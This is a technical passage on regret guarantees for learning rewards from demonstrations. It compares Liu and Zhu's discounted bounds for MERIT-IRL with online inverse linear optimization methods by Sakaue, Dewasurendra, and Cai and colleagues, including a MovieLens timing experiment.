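Theorists usually judge online learning by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

Regret = Σ Lₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σ Lₜ(θ)

If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the learner's average loss approaches or falls below that of the best fixed parameters. This is a difficult standard for a neural network, whose loss may have many local minima. Liu and Zhu therefore use local regret in the nonlinear case:

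Local regret = Σₜ ‖ (1/(t+1)) Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ ∇Lᵢ(θₜ) ‖²

Each term in the local regret is the squared length of the gradient of the average loss so far. It is zero wherever that average is flat, including at poor local minima. For example, a learner stuck at a local minimum with a loss of 10 has no local regret, even if another minimum has a loss of 1. Its ordinary regret, however, grows by 9 at every step.

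Liu and Zhu prove that regret grows at most like log T when both the true and learned rewards are linear. For nonlinear rewards, they prove that local regret grows at most roughly like √T log T. At T = 1,000 these expressions are about 7 and 218, but that doesn't show that learning is some 30 times faster with linear rewards. The first bound limits a sum of losses, the second limits a sum of squared gradients, and each has its own unknown constants. The experiments used only neural rewards, so they don't compare the two cases either.

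The discounting in Lₜ weakens both results further. Suppose that each loss lies between 0 and C before discounting. Regret can then never exceed

C(1 + γ + γ² + …) = C/(1 − γ)

With C = 5 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 500, however long the path. A program that never updates its reward stays within the same limit. Local regret also has a fixed limit. If the gradients have length at most G before discounting, as Liu and Zhu's assumptions ensure, the average gradient at step t has length at most G/((1−γ)(t+1)), so the squares of these lengths add up to less than 1.65G²/(1−γ)². On long paths, both of Liu and Zhu's bounds are therefore weaker than limits that hold without any learning, so the case for MERIT-IRL rests on its experiments.

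A useful comparison of linear and nonlinear rewards would need results that use undiscounted losses and the same measure for both. Researchers have such results for a simpler problem in which each demonstration is a single choice.

### Online inverse linear optimization

In this problem, the learner sees a new set of options in each round, with k features for each option. It recommends the option x̂ₜ that is best under its estimated weights ŵₜ, and then sees the expert's choice xₜ, which is best under the true weights w*. Its regret is the value lost by following the recommendations:

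R_T = Σ w*·(xₜ − x̂ₜ)

The learner never observes w* or its own losses. In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, Dewasurendra (2026) describes this as apprenticeship learning with a single step. Choices don't affect later rounds, so there is nothing to plan. A whole route can count as one option if its features are totals along the route, but the learner must then solve a planning problem to recommend a route, and it updates only after each complete trip.

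A simple update adds a multiple of xₜ − x̂ₜ to the weights, much like the robot arm's update after a push. Bärmann and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of method keeps regret to the order of √T. Later researchers reduced the bound to the order of k log T by tracking the region of weights that could explain the expert's choices. The description of that region grows with every choice. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate that the best of these methods needs on the order of k⁵T³ operations per round. With 20 features and 1,000 rounds, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per round.

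#### Logarithmic regret at a fixed cost per round

Sakaue and colleagues achieved the same k log T with work per round that does not grow with T. They use the online Newton step, which keeps a matrix of the directions that past errors have covered and takes smaller steps in directions it already knows well. Let

qₜ = (ŵₜ − w*)·(x̂ₜ − xₜ)

Because x̂ₜ is best under ŵₜ and xₜ is best under w*, qₜ is never negative and is at least as large as the loss in that round. For a suitable step size η, the online Newton step guarantees that

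Σ (ηqₜ − η²qₜ²) ≤ c k log T

for some constant c. If qₜ never exceeds B and η = 1/(5B), the squared term is at most a fifth of the first, so Σ qₜ is at most 6.25Bc k log T. In general online learning the corresponding terms can be negative, this step fails, and √T is the best possible rate. The expert's optimality is what makes faster learning possible. If the expert's choices fall short of the best by a total of Δ, a variant of the method adds a term of order √(Δ k log T).

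#### Regret that stops growing

In August 2026, Dewasurendra removed the dependence on T altogether with a voting method. The learner lists enough candidate rewards to approximate every possible reward at each of several levels of accuracy. Each candidate votes for the options it rates as nearly best, and the learner recommends the option with the largest weighted vote. After the expert chooses, the learner deletes every candidate that did not vote for the expert's choice and doubles the weight of those that voted for it but not for the recommendation.

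The total weight starts at 1 and never rises. A candidate close to the true reward is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a large error. If that weight starts at 1/1,000, it can double at most nine times, so the learner can make at most nine large errors.

The number of candidates grows exponentially with k, which makes the method impractical for most problems. A month later, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave an algorithm for linear rewards with regret of order k. Each round takes only about k² operations, plus the work of finding the best option. The algorithm changes how the matrix of past directions grows, which removes the logarithm from the regret bound. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result, and the researchers verified the proof.

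When the weights and options have length at most 1, Cai and colleagues' method has a total regret of at most about 20.8 times the number of features, or 416 for 20 features. A single recommendation can lose at most 2, so with 20 features the total could not exceed 416 in the first 200 rounds or so even without the guarantee. The expert's choices need not be optimal, as long as each is at least as good as the learner's by the expert's own standards.

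#### The same measure for linear and neural rewards

Dewasurendra's analysis also covers neural networks. For a linear reward with 20 features, total regret is at most about 95 times the largest possible loss in one round. For a neural network with p weights, the limit is more than 3p times that loss. Liu and Zhu's network has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so its limit is more than 12,000 times that loss. Regret eventually stops growing in both cases, but the neural network may need far more observations before the guarantee becomes useful. These are upper limits, and a real network may learn much faster.

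Dewasurendra also timed the voting method on film ratings from ten users of the MovieLens website. A model fitted in advance supplied everything about each user's reward except one unknown angle, for which the method needed 4,810 candidates. In each of 256 rounds per user, the learner recommended one of ten films and then saw which one the user had rated highest. The computation for all ten users took 1.62 seconds of processor time, or about 0.6 milliseconds per round, including a simpler method run for comparison. The voting method's average total loss was 3.53, compared with 7.74 for the simpler method. This speed depends on having only one unknown number per user. A fast version for rewards with many unknown parameters, such as neural networks, remains an open problem.
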